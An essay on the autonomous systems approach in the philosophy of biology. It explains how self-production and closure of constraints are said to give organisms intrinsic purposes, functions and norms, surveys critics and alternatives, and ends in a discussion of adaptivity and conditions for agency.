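# Intrinsic Purpose in the Theory of Autonomous Systems, and the Case of Engineered and Hybrid Systems

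## Purposes given from outside and purposes of a system's own

The autonomous systems approach is a family of theories in the philosophy of biology and cognitive science about what makes a living thing a unit in its own right. An organism continually makes and repairs its own parts, and proponents of the approach take autonomy to be this self-production. Most now make the stronger claim that a system that maintains itself in this way has a goal, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Such a goal is called an intrinsic purpose, while an extrinsic purpose is a goal that a designer or user gives to a thing.

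### A knife, a thermostat and a bacterium

A knife is for cutting because somebody made it to cut. If somebody else uses it to open tins of paint, it is for that too, since its physical makeup doesn't determine which purpose it has. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2014), the philosophers of biology Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich use the knife as their example of extrinsic purpose. They accept that its purpose has some bearing on its existence, since its maker had a use in mind, but a knife's goal is not to maintain itself.

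A thermostat is a harder case because it does something. It switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room rises above it, and it keeps correcting if someone opens a window. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and control, defined the goal of such a mechanism as the range within which it holds some quantity. Mossio and Bich object that this definition applies in the same way no matter who sets the range. A person sets the thermostat's range and can change it to a temperature that suits nobody without harming the thermostat.

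A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli*, in water with more sugar at one end, swims in fairly straight runs. Between runs it tumbles and comes out facing a new, random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away, and on balance it drifts up the gradient. Biologists call this chemotaxis. As a control mechanism, it is no harder to understand than the thermostat, and Mossio and Bich acknowledge that scientists have offered explanations of it that don't refer to goals.

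The difference is that the bacterium takes in the sugar and uses it as fuel and as raw material for its membrane, its enzymes, the receptors that detect sugar and the filaments that drive it through the water. If it goes without food for long enough, these parts decay and the bacterium dies. No designer or user made sugar good for it. Autonomy theorists think that this loop, in which swimming leads to food and food keeps the bacterium alive to swim, is enough for it to have a goal of its own. Their critics agree that the loop exists but deny that it amounts to a goal.

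### Kant's natural purposes

Teleology explains something by the end it serves. Physicists gave it up because it appears to let an effect determine its own cause. If an organism swims to get food, for example, the food explains the swimming, even though the swimming comes first. This difficulty does not arise in human affairs, because people can have an end in mind before they act. Immanuel Kant gives the example of a house and its rent in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), also translated as *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, which is the usual starting point for this debate. The house brings in the rent, but the thought of the rent led the owner to build the house.

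Organisms are puzzling because no such owner is apparent. Kant argues that we cannot establish purposes in nature just by looking at what things are good for. Pines grow best on sand, and an ancient sea left great tracts of sand in the north, but it does not follow that the sea withdrew for the sake of the pines. Snow lets the people of Lapland travel by sledge, but to call this the purpose of snow, one would first have to show why anyone must live in Lapland. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, part of the same book, Kant uses the term external purposiveness for the relation in which one thing in nature serves another as a means. This relation never settles whether the thing has a purpose in itself.

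In section 64 of the Critique of Judgment, Kant describes a tree as "both cause and effect of itself" in three ways. First, a tree produces another tree of the same kind, so the kind produces itself. Second, a single tree produces itself as it grows, because it converts the matter it takes in into a substance of its own. Third, the parts of a tree sustain one another. The tree produces the leaves, and the leaves sustain the tree, which will die if it loses them repeatedly.

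In section 65, Kant draws from the example two conditions for what he calls a natural purpose. First, the existence and form of the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. Second, the parts must combine into a whole by being cause and effect of each other's form.

A watch meets the first condition, since nobody would cut a brass wheel to that size with those teeth except for a watch. Kant calls a thing that meets only this condition "a mere work of art", the product of someone who had an idea of the whole and assembled the parts to fit. The watch fails the second condition because one wheel moves another without producing it. A watch also doesn't replace a lost wheel or repair itself. Rebecca Riccardo Cuciniello, in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (2026), likewise argues that organisms and artefacts share the first condition,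 and that only the circular production of parts makes a purpose natural. The bacterium meets both conditions. Its enzymes build its membrane, and without the membrane the enzymes would drift apart and stop working.

Modern summaries of Kant's discussion can easily miss two points. First, a thing's inner purpose does not explain why the thing exists. A blade of grass is a natural purpose because of its internal form, but this leaves open whether grass exists for the sake of cattle, or cattle for the sake of people. Second, the same body can have both inner and outer purposes. An ox is an organism, and a farmer also uses it to plough. Mossio and Bich usefully sort systems into physical systems without purposes, artefacts with purposes from a designer or user, and organisms with purposes of their own, but an organism like the ox keeps its own purposes when it also serves a user's.

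Kant held that the concept of a natural purpose is regulative, not constitutive, meaning that it guides how people investigate organisms but does not establish that organisms really have purposes. He argued that people understand a whole as the effect of its parts. Where the parts seem to depend on the whole, people can make sense of this only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first, as it did with the house. A different sort of understanding might find mechanism sufficient. Kant therefore denied that teleology is a proper part of natural science. He still thought that anatomists cannot work without assuming that each organ is there for something, and that no human being can hope to understand even a blade of grass from mechanical causes alone.

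Andrea Gambarotto and Auguste Nahas, in *Teleology and the Organism* (2022), trace two traditions from this position. The heuristic tradition keeps Kant's restriction and treats talk of purposes as a tool for finding mechanisms. Thinkers in the naturalistic tradition believe that Kant discovered a real feature of organisms but lacked the means to explain how it fits into nature. The autonomous systems approach belongs to the second tradition. Its proponents accept Kant's description of an organism but reject his restriction, so his doubt remains an objection to their view.

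### Teleonomy, function and norm

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" so that biologists could again say that a turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs without implying that the future eggs cause it to do so. Ernst Mayr later limited the word to processes that a programme, such as the one he saw in the genome, guides towards an end. He contrasted these with "teleomatic" processes, in which natural laws alone determine the end state, as when a stone falls under gravity.

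A teleonomic explanation appeals to evolutionary history. The bacterium swims towards sugar because it inherited machinery for doing so, and it inherited the machinery because ancestors that had it left more descendants. Autonomy theorists accept this history but do not think it accounts for the individual's purposes. Mossio and Bich argue that, in the evolutionary explanation, a trait's effects explain its existence only across the lineage, not within the individual bacterium. They add that selection can only act on individuals that already manage to survive and reproduce, and conclude that organisms' purposes have a source more fundamental than selection. The argument shows that selection depends on self-maintaining organisms, but it does not yet show that those organisms have purposes, since one can accept the dependence and still deny that self-maintenance is a goal.

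The same disagreement applies to the word "function", meaning what a part is for, as distinct from the other things it happens to do. On the mainstream evolutionary view, a part's function is the effect for which selection preserved that kind of part. Autonomy theorists instead define it as what the part now contributes to maintaining the organisation that in turn maintains the part. Mossio and Bich's version equates functions with the members of a closure of constraints, an arrangement in which the structures that channel an organism's processes depend on one another for their upkeep.

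Attributing a function to something implies a norm, which is a standard by which a system's states or actions count as going well or badly. A bacterial filament that does not turn is defective, whereas a pebble that stays where it is has not failed at anything. In *Autonomy and Development*, Tiago Rama explains that, for autonomy theorists, a part malfunctions when it does not do the causal work that the other parts depend on. A thermostat can also malfunction, but it does so by its owner's standard.

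### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Autonomy theorists use the word "autonomy" in a different sense from both engineers and moral philosophers. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without supervision. Stephanie Kim, Jacy Reese Anthis and Sarah Sebo reviewed the literature on human-robot interaction in 2024 and found that researchers rarely treat autonomy as more than the degree to which a robot operates without human intervention. Fabio Tollon, in a critique of talk about autonomous machines, notes that philosophers also use the word in a moral sense, in which a person's autonomy is the basis of moral responsibility.

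In *Autonomy* (2007), Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo distinguish behavioural autonomy, the engineer's sense of the word, from constitutive autonomy, the theorist's. Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, regardless of who or what made the system a unit. The standard can be very low. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the word for robots that carry their power and computing on board, and the computer scientist Stan Franklin counted a thermostat among autonomous agents. Constitutive autonomy belongs to a system that makes itself a unit. The biologist Francisco Varela, whose 1979 definition Froese and colleagues quote, required a network of processes that depend on one another for their own generation and that together mark the system off as a unit. This is close to the definition of autopoiesis, the self-producing organisation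 that Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana had ascribed to living things, except that the processes need not be physical production.

A system can have either kind of autonomy with little of the other. A driverless car may cross a city without help, but its driving does not build or repair the car. A bacterium in a laboratory flask builds its own membrane, even though it depends on a technician for warmth and sugar. Constitutive autonomy does not require independence from the environment, because a system that rebuilds itself has to draw matter and energy from outside. Theorists disagree about whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or is not, while the philosopher Mark Bickhard counts a system as more or less autonomous according to how it contributes to its own persistence.

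Froese and colleagues argue that so many devices meet the behavioural notion that it risks becoming meaningless, and that the constitutive notion excludes nearly everything people have built.

### The theorists, and the problem of things built for a purpose

Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) gave the approach the term "autonomy" for its subject, and made autonomy a wider category with autopoiesis as its best-known case. Varela and Maturana had at first insisted that autopoietic systems have no goals, and had allowed talk of purposes only as an aid to research. Varela changed his position in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, which returned to Kant's idea of natural purposes.

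Two groups have since developed the idea. Enactivists, including Evan Thompson (*Mind in Life*, 2007) and Ezequiel Di Paolo, hold that cognition arises as a self-maintaining body actively interacts with its surroundings. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) describe enactivism as the branch of autonomy theory that studies cognition and the mind. Alvaro Moreno, Mossio, Bich and others, who developed the organisational account, deal first with physiology and try to specify exactly which kind of circular dependence gives a system a purpose. Xabier Barandiaran has contributed to both approaches, working with Moreno on the norms of self-maintaining systems and with Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, on the norms of behaviour.

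These writers differ on a good deal, but Rama identifies a core view they share, that the goal of a living system is to maintain itself and that its norms and functions follow from that goal. The account is also synchronic, meaning that it is based on how a system is organised at present and not on how it came about.

That last feature is hard to apply to engineered systems. Kant's second condition requires that a thing's parts produce one another and that the thing owe nothing to an outside designer's concepts. These requirements went together in 1790, but a biologist can now modify a bacterium's genome so that it makes insulin, and the cell will still feed and repair itself while it serves someone else's purpose. A cleaning robot that drives back to its charger raises the reverse difficulty. It maintains its battery, but only so that it can clean, and it makes none of its own parts. If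 being autonomous already means having a purpose, an autonomy theorist must either deny that the robot is autonomous in the constitutive sense or explain how a thing built for its owner's ends acquired an end of its own. The theorist must also say whose purposes the bacterium's activity now serves, and what happens to the cell's own goal when making insulin slows its growth.

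## How self-production is said to give a system a goal

Many natural processes are cyclical. Rain fills rivers, rivers run into the sea, and seawater evaporates and falls again as rain, yet few people think that the rain has a goal. Autonomy theorists therefore have to explain what is special about the cycle in which a bacterium swims to food and the food keeps it able to swim. The most explicit explanation is the organisational account, which starts from the distinction between the changes that go on in a cell and the structures that direct them.

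### Processes and constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, use the word "process" for any change that alters, consumes or produces something. The breakdown of sugar in a cell is a process, and so is the movement of oxygen from the lungs to a muscle. A constraint is a structure that affects how a process goes while the process leaves it unchanged. More exactly, take a process A → B, in which A becomes B, and a structure C. C is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

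1. As far as B is concerned, the process goes differently at τ when C acts on it than when C does not.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same at τ while the process takes place.

An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, meets both conditions. Without it, the reaction might take centuries. The enzyme changes slightly when it binds to the starting material, but returns to its original state when it releases the product. Over much longer periods it decays. An enzyme is therefore a constraint at the time scale of the whole reaction, but not at shorter or longer ones. Blood vessels also meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, and without them the oxygen would only diffuse. They keep their shape during the trip, although the body grows new vessels over the years.

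The time scale τ measures the pace of a process, not how long it lasts. A bacterium may digest lactose for days, but τ for its lactose-digesting enzyme is the time the enzyme needs to digest a given quantity.

A constraint is not supposed to give anything to the process it directs, but the heart seems to give energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio answer that the process is the conversion of chemical energy in the heart's muscle cells into the movement of blood. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which includes the shape of its chambers, its muscle fibres and the tissue that conducts its electrical signals. This architecture directs the energy and is much the same after a beat as before it.

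### How the constraints come to depend on one another

A sloping plank constrains how a ball rolls down it, but the rolling does nothing to produce or repair the plank, so the dependence runs only one way. The organisational account requires dependence in both directions, an idea that comes from two earlier writers.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen wrote a process and its cause as a mapping, f: A → B. If the process is a reaction, A stands for the starting materials, B for the products and f for the enzyme. Rosen used Aristotle's terms, calling A the material cause of B and f its efficient cause. Since enzymes wear out, something must make f. This maker can be written as a second mapping, g, which turns some of the products in B into f. But g wears out too and needs a maker, and so on without end, unless the system's own activity produces the makers as well. In *Life Itself* (1991),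 Rosen held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed to efficient causation, meaning that it produces all of its efficient causes itself, though it still takes in materials from outside.

Rosen thought this closure gave final causes a place in science again. If x brings about y, and y helps to keep x in existence, then y is the final cause of x. Mossio and Bich stress that no cause here acts backwards in time, since today's products go into tomorrow's enzymes. Rosen gets a circle because he leaves time out and records only which component depends on which. Mossio and Bich object that his scheme is too abstract for a biologist to identify the efficient causes in a real cell.

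Stuart Kauffman, in *Investigations* (2000), approached the circle from thermodynamics. He took from the chemist Peter Atkins the idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Hot gas pushes a piston when a cylinder confines it, whereas in the open it only spreads its heat. An engineer has to supply the cylinder and piston, but in what Kauffman calls a work-constraint cycle, the system uses part of its work to build the constraints that allow it to do work. This explains how a system can do the work of maintaining itself, but leaves open how its constraints must be related to one another.

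Montévil and Mossio fill that gap by treating Rosen's efficient causes as constraints in their own sense. One constraint depends on another, they say, when the other acts on a process that produces features the first needs for its work. The dependence is direct if no later process has to finish the job. A set of constraints then has closure if it meets three conditions:

1. Each constraint depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
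2. At least one other constraint in the set depends, directly or indirectly, on each constraint.
3. Nobody could divide the set into two sets that are each closed.

A closed set may still rely on constraints outside it, such as the walls of a laboratory flask.

### Three constraints in a cell

In a cell, an enzyme carries out the last step in making lipids, the fatty molecules that form the cell's membrane. A protein in the membrane, called a transporter, lets in amino acids from outside. The cell makes all its proteins, including the enzyme, from amino acids.

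| Constraint | Process it directs | What it helps to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Smaller molecules join to form lipids | Membrane |
| Membrane | New transporter proteins fold and settle into position | Transporter |
| Transporter | Amino acids enter the cell | Enzyme |

None of the three constraints (the transporters, the enzymes and the membrane) maintains itself. If the transporters jam, the cell runs short of amino acids and stops replacing its enzymes. The old enzymes decay, lipid production falls, and the membrane deteriorates until it can no longer hold transporters in place. Each constraint lasts only because it contributes to a whole that maintains it in return. The amino acids and lipid ingredients are not constraints on these processes, because the cell uses them up.

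The three also work at different speeds. The enzyme makes a lipid much faster than the cell makes an enzyme, whereas the membrane encloses the cell for its whole life, far longer than any one lipid takes to make. Montévil and Mossio point out that closure always requires a mix of speeds. If every constraint in a ring acted faster than the one that produces it, following the ring all the way round would imply that the enzyme acts faster than itself.

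By Montévil and Mossio's strict definition, however, this small cell does not yet have closure. Ribosomes must first assemble the amino acids into proteins, so the enzyme depends on the transporter only indirectly. One would have to add the ribosomes to the set, then whatever maintains them, and so on until every member depended directly on another. They concede that biologists usually lack such a complete list, so they propose ascribing closure to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. This makes the theory usable, but it also makes a claim that an actual organism has closure partly an extrapolation.

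### From closure to a goal

So far there has been no mention of purpose. Mossio and Bich introduce it with an argument that one can set out in six steps:

1. A system determines itself if the effects of its activity help to establish and maintain the conditions it needs in order to exist.
2. A circle of causes is not enough for this. The system must also produce some of the constraints that direct its own activity.
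3. An organism does produce such constraints, because its constraints have closure.
4. An organism therefore determines itself.
5. If a system determines itself, the conditions of existence that its activity helps to maintain are the goal of that activity.
6. An organism's goal is therefore its own conditions of existence.

This goal is the system's continued existence, so no designer or user has to supply it. The approach therefore counts as a theory of intrinsic purpose as well as a theory of how organisms stay alive.

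Premises 1 to 4 concern causes and how Mossio and Bich propose to classify them. A critic could accept all four and still think that organisms have no goals, so the argument depends on premise 5, that an effect is the goal if it helps to maintain its cause.

That step relies on the circle allowing a thing's effects to explain why it exists. An explanation of why a living body still has a heart has to mention pumping, because a heart that had stopped would have decayed along with the rest of the body. By contrast, one can explain why a stone is lying in a field without mentioning anything it does. If explaining something by its end means no more than this, premise 5 is true almost by definition.

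People usually also think of a goal as something a system can fail to reach, and count that failure as going badly. Mossio and Bich think self-production accounts for this too, because an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. But this is only a condition for existing. A river must keep receiving water or cease to exist, and it does not follow that the river does badly when it dries up. In *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), Miguel García-Valdecasas similarly distinguishes teleological explanations from conditional ones, in which one thing is necessary for another. He observes that hearts are necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation.

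Mossio and Bich can rule out heart attacks as a goal of hearts, and heat and waste as goals of a cell, because these effects do nothing to keep the system that produces them in existence. The circle gives them a principled way to pick out one effect from the many that a system has. They can use it to say which state would be an organism's goal if the organism had one, but this does not show that it has one. To reach that conclusion, an autonomy theorist could treat premise 5 as a definition and defend it by its usefulness to biology. The alternative is to add the premise that continued existence is good for the organism, which is not part of any description of constraints.

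A further complication is that some cells carry machinery for destroying themselves. In a human embryo, cells between the developing fingers die, and the fingers separate. Mossio and Bich hold that both a multicellular organism and its cells have closure, which would give each cell the goal of maintaining itself. The self-destructive machinery serves the embryo's goal but defeats the cell's. Two systems can have conflicting goals without contradiction, but the goal a piece of machinery serves is then not always that of the smallest system with closure that contains it.

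### When a part has a function

If the whole has a goal, its parts can have functions in relation to that goal. According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, a part has a function if and only if three things are true:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
2. The organisation of the system helps to produce and maintain the part.
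3. The system is organisationally differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart helps maintain the body by pumping blood, which delivers nutrients, removes waste and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive. It also produces lungs, kidneys and many other structures that contribute in their own ways. So the heart has the function of pumping blood. Oxygen is just as necessary, but the body does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional.

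Mossio and colleagues present this as a version of a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s: X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. They explain the heart's presence by what it does in the body that has it now, whereas selection theorists explain it by what hearts did in that body's ancestors.

A part can have a function without being vital. People can live without sight, but a sighted person uses their eyes to find food and move around. Mossio and colleagues use the term "regime of self-maintenance" for each way a member of a given class can keep itself going, and someone who goes blind shifts to a different regime. They also distinguish a part's primary function, which belongs to the most basic regime that produces the part, from secondary functions in more complex regimes. On this basis they allow that the sound of the heartbeat might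 have a secondary function, since it helps doctors diagnose patients and so keep hearts beating. Few biologists would say that a heart is for making a sound. The example suggests that almost any effect could become a function if one drew the system's boundary widely enough, in this case to include medical care.

### Rivers, flames, hurricanes and autocatalytic sets

The organisational account should not imply that every cyclic process has a goal, and its defenders have tested it on several non-living cases. The philosopher Georg Toepfer accepts that the water cycle is teleological. Mossio and Bich reject this because each stage of the cycle simply turns into the next. Clouds become rain and rain becomes rivers, but the water is directed by the slope of the ground, a constraint that the cycle did not produce. Rivers do cut into their beds, but Mossio and Bich reply that the cycle would exist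 even if they didn't, whereas an organism would not exist if it stopped renewing its constraints.

This difference between a river and a cell is real, and it does not depend on a prior feeling about which of them is alive. But it concerns only the water. Mossio and Bich leave open whether an ecosystem, or a climate system that includes organisms, has closure and therefore a goal.

A candle flame is a more difficult case. The philosopher Mark Bickhard points out that a flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises the wax that feeds it, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off waste. Similarly, a hurricane draws in moist air over a warm sea. As the air rises, the moisture condenses and releases heat, which keeps the air rising and draws in more. In both cases, a large-scale pattern helps maintain the conditions in which it can persist.

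In 2009 Mossio and colleagues accepted that flames and hurricanes have closure, which at that time they defined more loosely, as any circular dependence between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale events that make it up. They also accepted that closure was enough for a goal and a norm. But they denied that the parts of a flame have functions, because all its ingredients contribute to one pattern and one cannot separate their contributions. Bickhard's list of several contributions is consistent with this, because the flame as a whole makes all of them.

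By 2014, closure had come to require several constraints that depend on one another, and a flame has at most one, the flame itself. Mossio and Bich report disagreement over whether it has even that one. Bickhard and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo think that patterns like flames do constrain themselves. Others, including the physicists Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein, think that outside conditions fully determine them. In a 2012 paper, Bich had suggested that an observer projects self-determination onto them. Mossio and Bich conclude that if a flame does constrain itself, then on the organisational account it must have a minimal intrinsic purpose.

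Mossio and Bich are right that consistency requires attributing a purpose to a flame, though many readers will find this absurd, because premise 5 sets no minimum complexity for a system. Moss (2024) raises the underlying question of whether norms can begin with the living cell or whether a thorough naturalist must also look for their precursors in non-living nature. An organisational theorist who makes closure the threshold for purpose avoids attributing goals to flames, but then has to explain why several constraints that maintain one another give a system a purpose when one constraint that maintains itself does not.

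An autocatalytic set, a group of molecules that speed up one another's production, comes closer to a cell. For example, A helps produce B, B helps produce C, and C helps produce A. The catalysts survive the reactions they speed up, so they are constraints. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues classed autocatalytic networks as self-maintaining, but said that a variety of chemicals is not enough to give such a network functions. Mossio and Bich later wrote that they knew of no clear non-living example of closure outside theoretical and computer models. They counted autocatalytic sets among these models. They added that any real chemical network with closure would be complex enough to be on the border between living and non-living, and that they would accept that it had a purpose.

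### García-Valdecasas's three objections

García-Valdecasas agrees with autonomy theorists that organisms have real purposes, but denies that self-production explains them. He uses non-living systems to object to autopoiesis in particular. An autocatalytic set, he argues, consists of processes that depend on one another and form a unit that resists disturbance, as Varela required, yet it does not act for the sake of anything, and each new molecule it makes is just another molecule. Maturana and Varela had excluded such sets because something else, such as a test tube, contains them. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion arbitrary, since Varela also held that living depends on the process and not on the materials that carry it out.

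An autonomy theorist can answer that a membrane is more than a material because it keeps the catalysts close enough together to react. A set that makes its own membrane therefore maintains a condition that a chemist has to provide for a set in a test tube. Mossio and Bich would also reject García-Valdecasas's claim that a catalytic set has no goal, since they would ascribe one to any chemical network with closure. Citing the catalytic set as a counterexample to their view assumes that the view is wrong.

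His next objection is to the organisational account and concerns who benefits. For García-Valdecasas, as for Aristotle, an end is always some good, and a good must be good for someone or something. Closure gives a list of constraints that support one another, but he doubts that such a list amounts to an individual. He thinks a further, higher-order constraint must hold them together. Justin Garson, a philosopher who specialises in theories of function, has made a similar point about individuality.

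Montévil and Mossio's definition answers part of this objection. They require that the closed set be impossible to split in two, and they use closure to mark where one organism stops and another begins. In their example, some people in a group hunt and others cook. The cooks depend on the hunters only indirectly, because other processes come between the hunting and the upkeep of the cooks' bodies. Each person is therefore a closed system, but the group as a whole is not one in the strict sense. This identifies an individual well enough, but it does not show that persisting benefits that individual. García-Valdecasas has found the same gap here as the one at premise 5.

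The last of the three objections comes from thermodynamics. García-Valdecasas appeals to the principle of maximum entropy production, according to which self-organising systems arrange themselves to use up differences in energy or material as fast as possible. A whirlpool, for example, drains the water that drives it. Because such systems destroy the conditions they depend on, he thinks it is wrong to describe them as directed at their own continuation. The objection has force against anyone who ascribes a goal to a flame or a hurricane, but less against the organisational account of cells, because Mossio and Bich distinguish closure from this kind of self-organisation. Using up its supplies is also weak evidence that a system lacks a goal, since bacteria in a sealed flask will multiply until they run out of sugar.

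### Teleodynamics

García-Valdecasas prefers the theory of teleodynamics, which the anthropologist Terrence Deacon set out in *Incomplete Nature* (2012). Its main idea is that two self-organising processes, each of which would exhaust itself alone, can become linked so that each stops the other from doing so.

Deacon's model of how this might have started is a hypothetical object called an autogen, which resembles a virus that needs no host. It contains a set of molecules that catalyse one another's production. One by-product of these reactions is a molecule that spontaneously assembles into a shell, as the proteins of a virus do. The shell is most likely to form where the reactions are fastest, so it tends to enclose the catalysts. This keeps them from drifting apart or using up everything around them, and the reactions stop when the raw material inside runs out. If something later breaks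 the shell in a place with fresh material, the reactions start again and build a new shell, or possibly two if the pieces scatter.

The autogen has an advantage over the flame as a model of life because, unlike a flame, it can stop and later restart. García-Valdecasas argues that it also supplies the missing beneficiary, because the link between its two processes is a higher-order constraint that serves to preserve the whole, and the whole benefits.

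This is probably not a real alternative to closure. In an autogen the catalysts produce the shell and the shell preserves the catalysts, which is nearly the same as two constraints maintaining each other, except that each also holds the other back. García-Valdecasas insists that the difference is deeper, because teleodynamics describes a transition to systems that act for their own benefit. He anticipates the objection that this assumes what it needs to explain, and responds by defining the self as the physical state in which the tendencies to self-repair and self-regulation persist, and treating that state as the target. But he then moves from what a system's activity maintains to what the activity is for, which is the step he criticised in the organisational account. A critic who rejects premise 5 has no more reason to accept it about an autogen than about a bacterium.

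### Objections to organisational functions

Other critics attack the definition of a function rather than the goal of the whole. Garson's best-known complaint is that the theory is too liberal, because things that are plainly not alive appear to satisfy it. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson has mistaken the kind of theory it is. On this reading, closure of constraints is a general model that leaves out detail on purpose, as scientific models do, rather than a definition that a single odd case could refute. This is a good defence of closure as a research tool, but it weakens the argument about purpose. A model can be useful without being literally true of everything it covers, so the usefulness of closure would not show that the systems it describes really have goals.

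The theory may also be too narrow. Corti (2022), in *The ‘Is’ and the ‘Ought’ of the Animal Organism*, reviews several objections of this sort, including one from the philosopher Marc Artiga. He points out that a deaf person's body still maintains the ears although they no longer hear. Hearing therefore does not seem to keep ears in existence, and the explanation that worked for the heart fails for ears. Defenders reply that hearing contributes to the regime of self-maintenance of people who can hear. Corti finds this unsatisfactory, with some reason. The reply shows that hearing affects how a person lives, but the definition was also meant to explain why the person has ears.

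Sperm presents a more serious problem because it does nothing to maintain the man who produces it, yet hardly anyone would deny that it has a function. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues accepted that reproductive parts have no function in relation to the individual, and looked for one in a larger system. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), Saborido, Mossio and Moreno take that system to include both the parent and the offspring, so that sperm helps to maintain an organisation that lasts longer than either.

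Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that this rescue turns the organisational account into the kind of theory it was supposed to replace. His father's sperm, not his own, helped to produce a man, so the sperm he has now exists because of what earlier sperm did. This explanation is historical, like one by natural selection, and no longer rests on the system's present organisation alone.

Mossio and Saborido reply that they use the same test for sperm as for hearts and change only the system they apply it to. The constraints still depend on one another, in a chain that extends beyond one generation. They can also cite Montévil and Mossio's point that closure is always a pattern of dependence abstracted from time, even within one body. That is true, but it helps the critics as much as the defenders. The heart exists now because its earlier beats kept it alive, not because of the beat it is making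 now. If we have to refer to earlier events to explain why a part exists, then even the standard example involves some history. The organisational account still differs from theories of natural selection, because it does not require that one variant ever outcompeted another. But it cannot easily claim that a snapshot of the present organisation explains why the parts are there.

Garson also objects that the theory leaves no room for malfunction. If a part has its function because it contributes to maintaining the body, then a heart that stops contributing no longer has a function, so it cannot malfunction. Mossio and colleagues had already answered in 2009 that one judges a faulty heart by the regimes open to the class of systems its owner belongs to. Later defenders have added that organisms can adjust their parts within a certain range, and that a part malfunctions when it works outside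 that range and hinders the adjustment. Corti finds another suggestion in Hegel, who held that a subsystem such as the circulation malfunctions when it works in isolation from the body or against it.

Appealing to a class gives a standard that a failing heart can fall short of. But a body whose heart has just stopped no longer maintains itself in any of the ways that define the class, so it must belong to the class for some other reason, such as its ancestry or its resemblance to other human beings. The standard for judging that the heart has failed then comes at least partly from outside the body's own organisation.

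## From self-maintenance to norms and agency

A bacterium that swims the wrong way for a second seems to have done something badly, but it wastes only a little energy and keeps producing itself. If an organism's norms come from its self-production, autonomy theorists have to explain how it can do something badly without dying.

### Adaptivity

In 2005 the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis gives a system only one norm, which is all or nothing. A system either produces itself or does not, so all states in which it does are equally good. By this standard, a person falling off a cliff is no worse off in mid-air than at the top, and has no reason to grab a branch on the way down.

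Di Paolo's solution was to add a capacity he called adaptivity. A system is viable as long as it can go on existing, and the boundary of viability is where this stops being true. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, quote his definition in full. In paraphrase, a system has adaptivity if it can, in some circumstances, regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings so that two things happen when those states are close enough to the boundary:

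1. The system distinguishes changes that are taking it towards the boundary from changes that are taking it away, and acts on the difference.
2. As a result, it turns changes of the harmful kind into changes of the safe kind, or at least brings them closer to that, so that it never arrives at the boundary still heading outwards.

A hypothetical cell bursts above 57°C because it cannot get rid of waste fast enough. Autopoiesis alone gives no reason to prefer 30°C to 56°C. On Di Paolo's account, a cell at 50°C that is warming up is worse off than one at the same temperature that is cooling down. If the warming cell detects the change and swims to cooler water, it has done well.

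Adaptivity makes the norm graded but doesn't explain why there is a norm at all. A thermostat also distinguishes a falling temperature from a rising one and acts on the difference. The cell differs because crossing its viability boundary would destroy it, so Di Paolo still needs self-production to make that boundary matter to the cell. It therefore remains doubtful whether continued existence is a goal.

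### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde built adaptivity into their definition of an agent. They began with ordinary usage, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. From this they drew three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

A system has individuality if it marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell's own processes determine what belongs to it, whereas a desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody groups them together.

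Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity in its environment. This is surprisingly hard to define. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor does it help to measure whether the system or the environment has more influence on events, because someone diving into the sea and someone falling off the cliff move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues decided that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment, and expressed this in three equations:

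dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since how each state changes depends on both. Q stands for the conditions under which the system and environment interact. In the third equation, the system changes some of these conditions, p, during a period T. For example, a diver who pushes off a cliff changes her situation from standing on rock to falling freely. The environment does not typically change the conditions in this systematic way.

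Normativity means that the system regulates the interaction by a standard of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several cases, including these:

| Interaction | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium swims up a food gradient under the influence of its metabolism | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, including its membrane | Yes: it drives the movement | Yes: it regulates the movement in a way that is tied to its self-maintenance | Yes |
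| A person has a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes: the body produces and maintains itself | Yes: the body drives the movement | No: the movement does not respond to any norm of the person's | No |
| A cat warms her kitten | Yes: the kitten produces and repairs itself | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: the warmth keeps the kitten viable | No, as far as the kitten is concerned |

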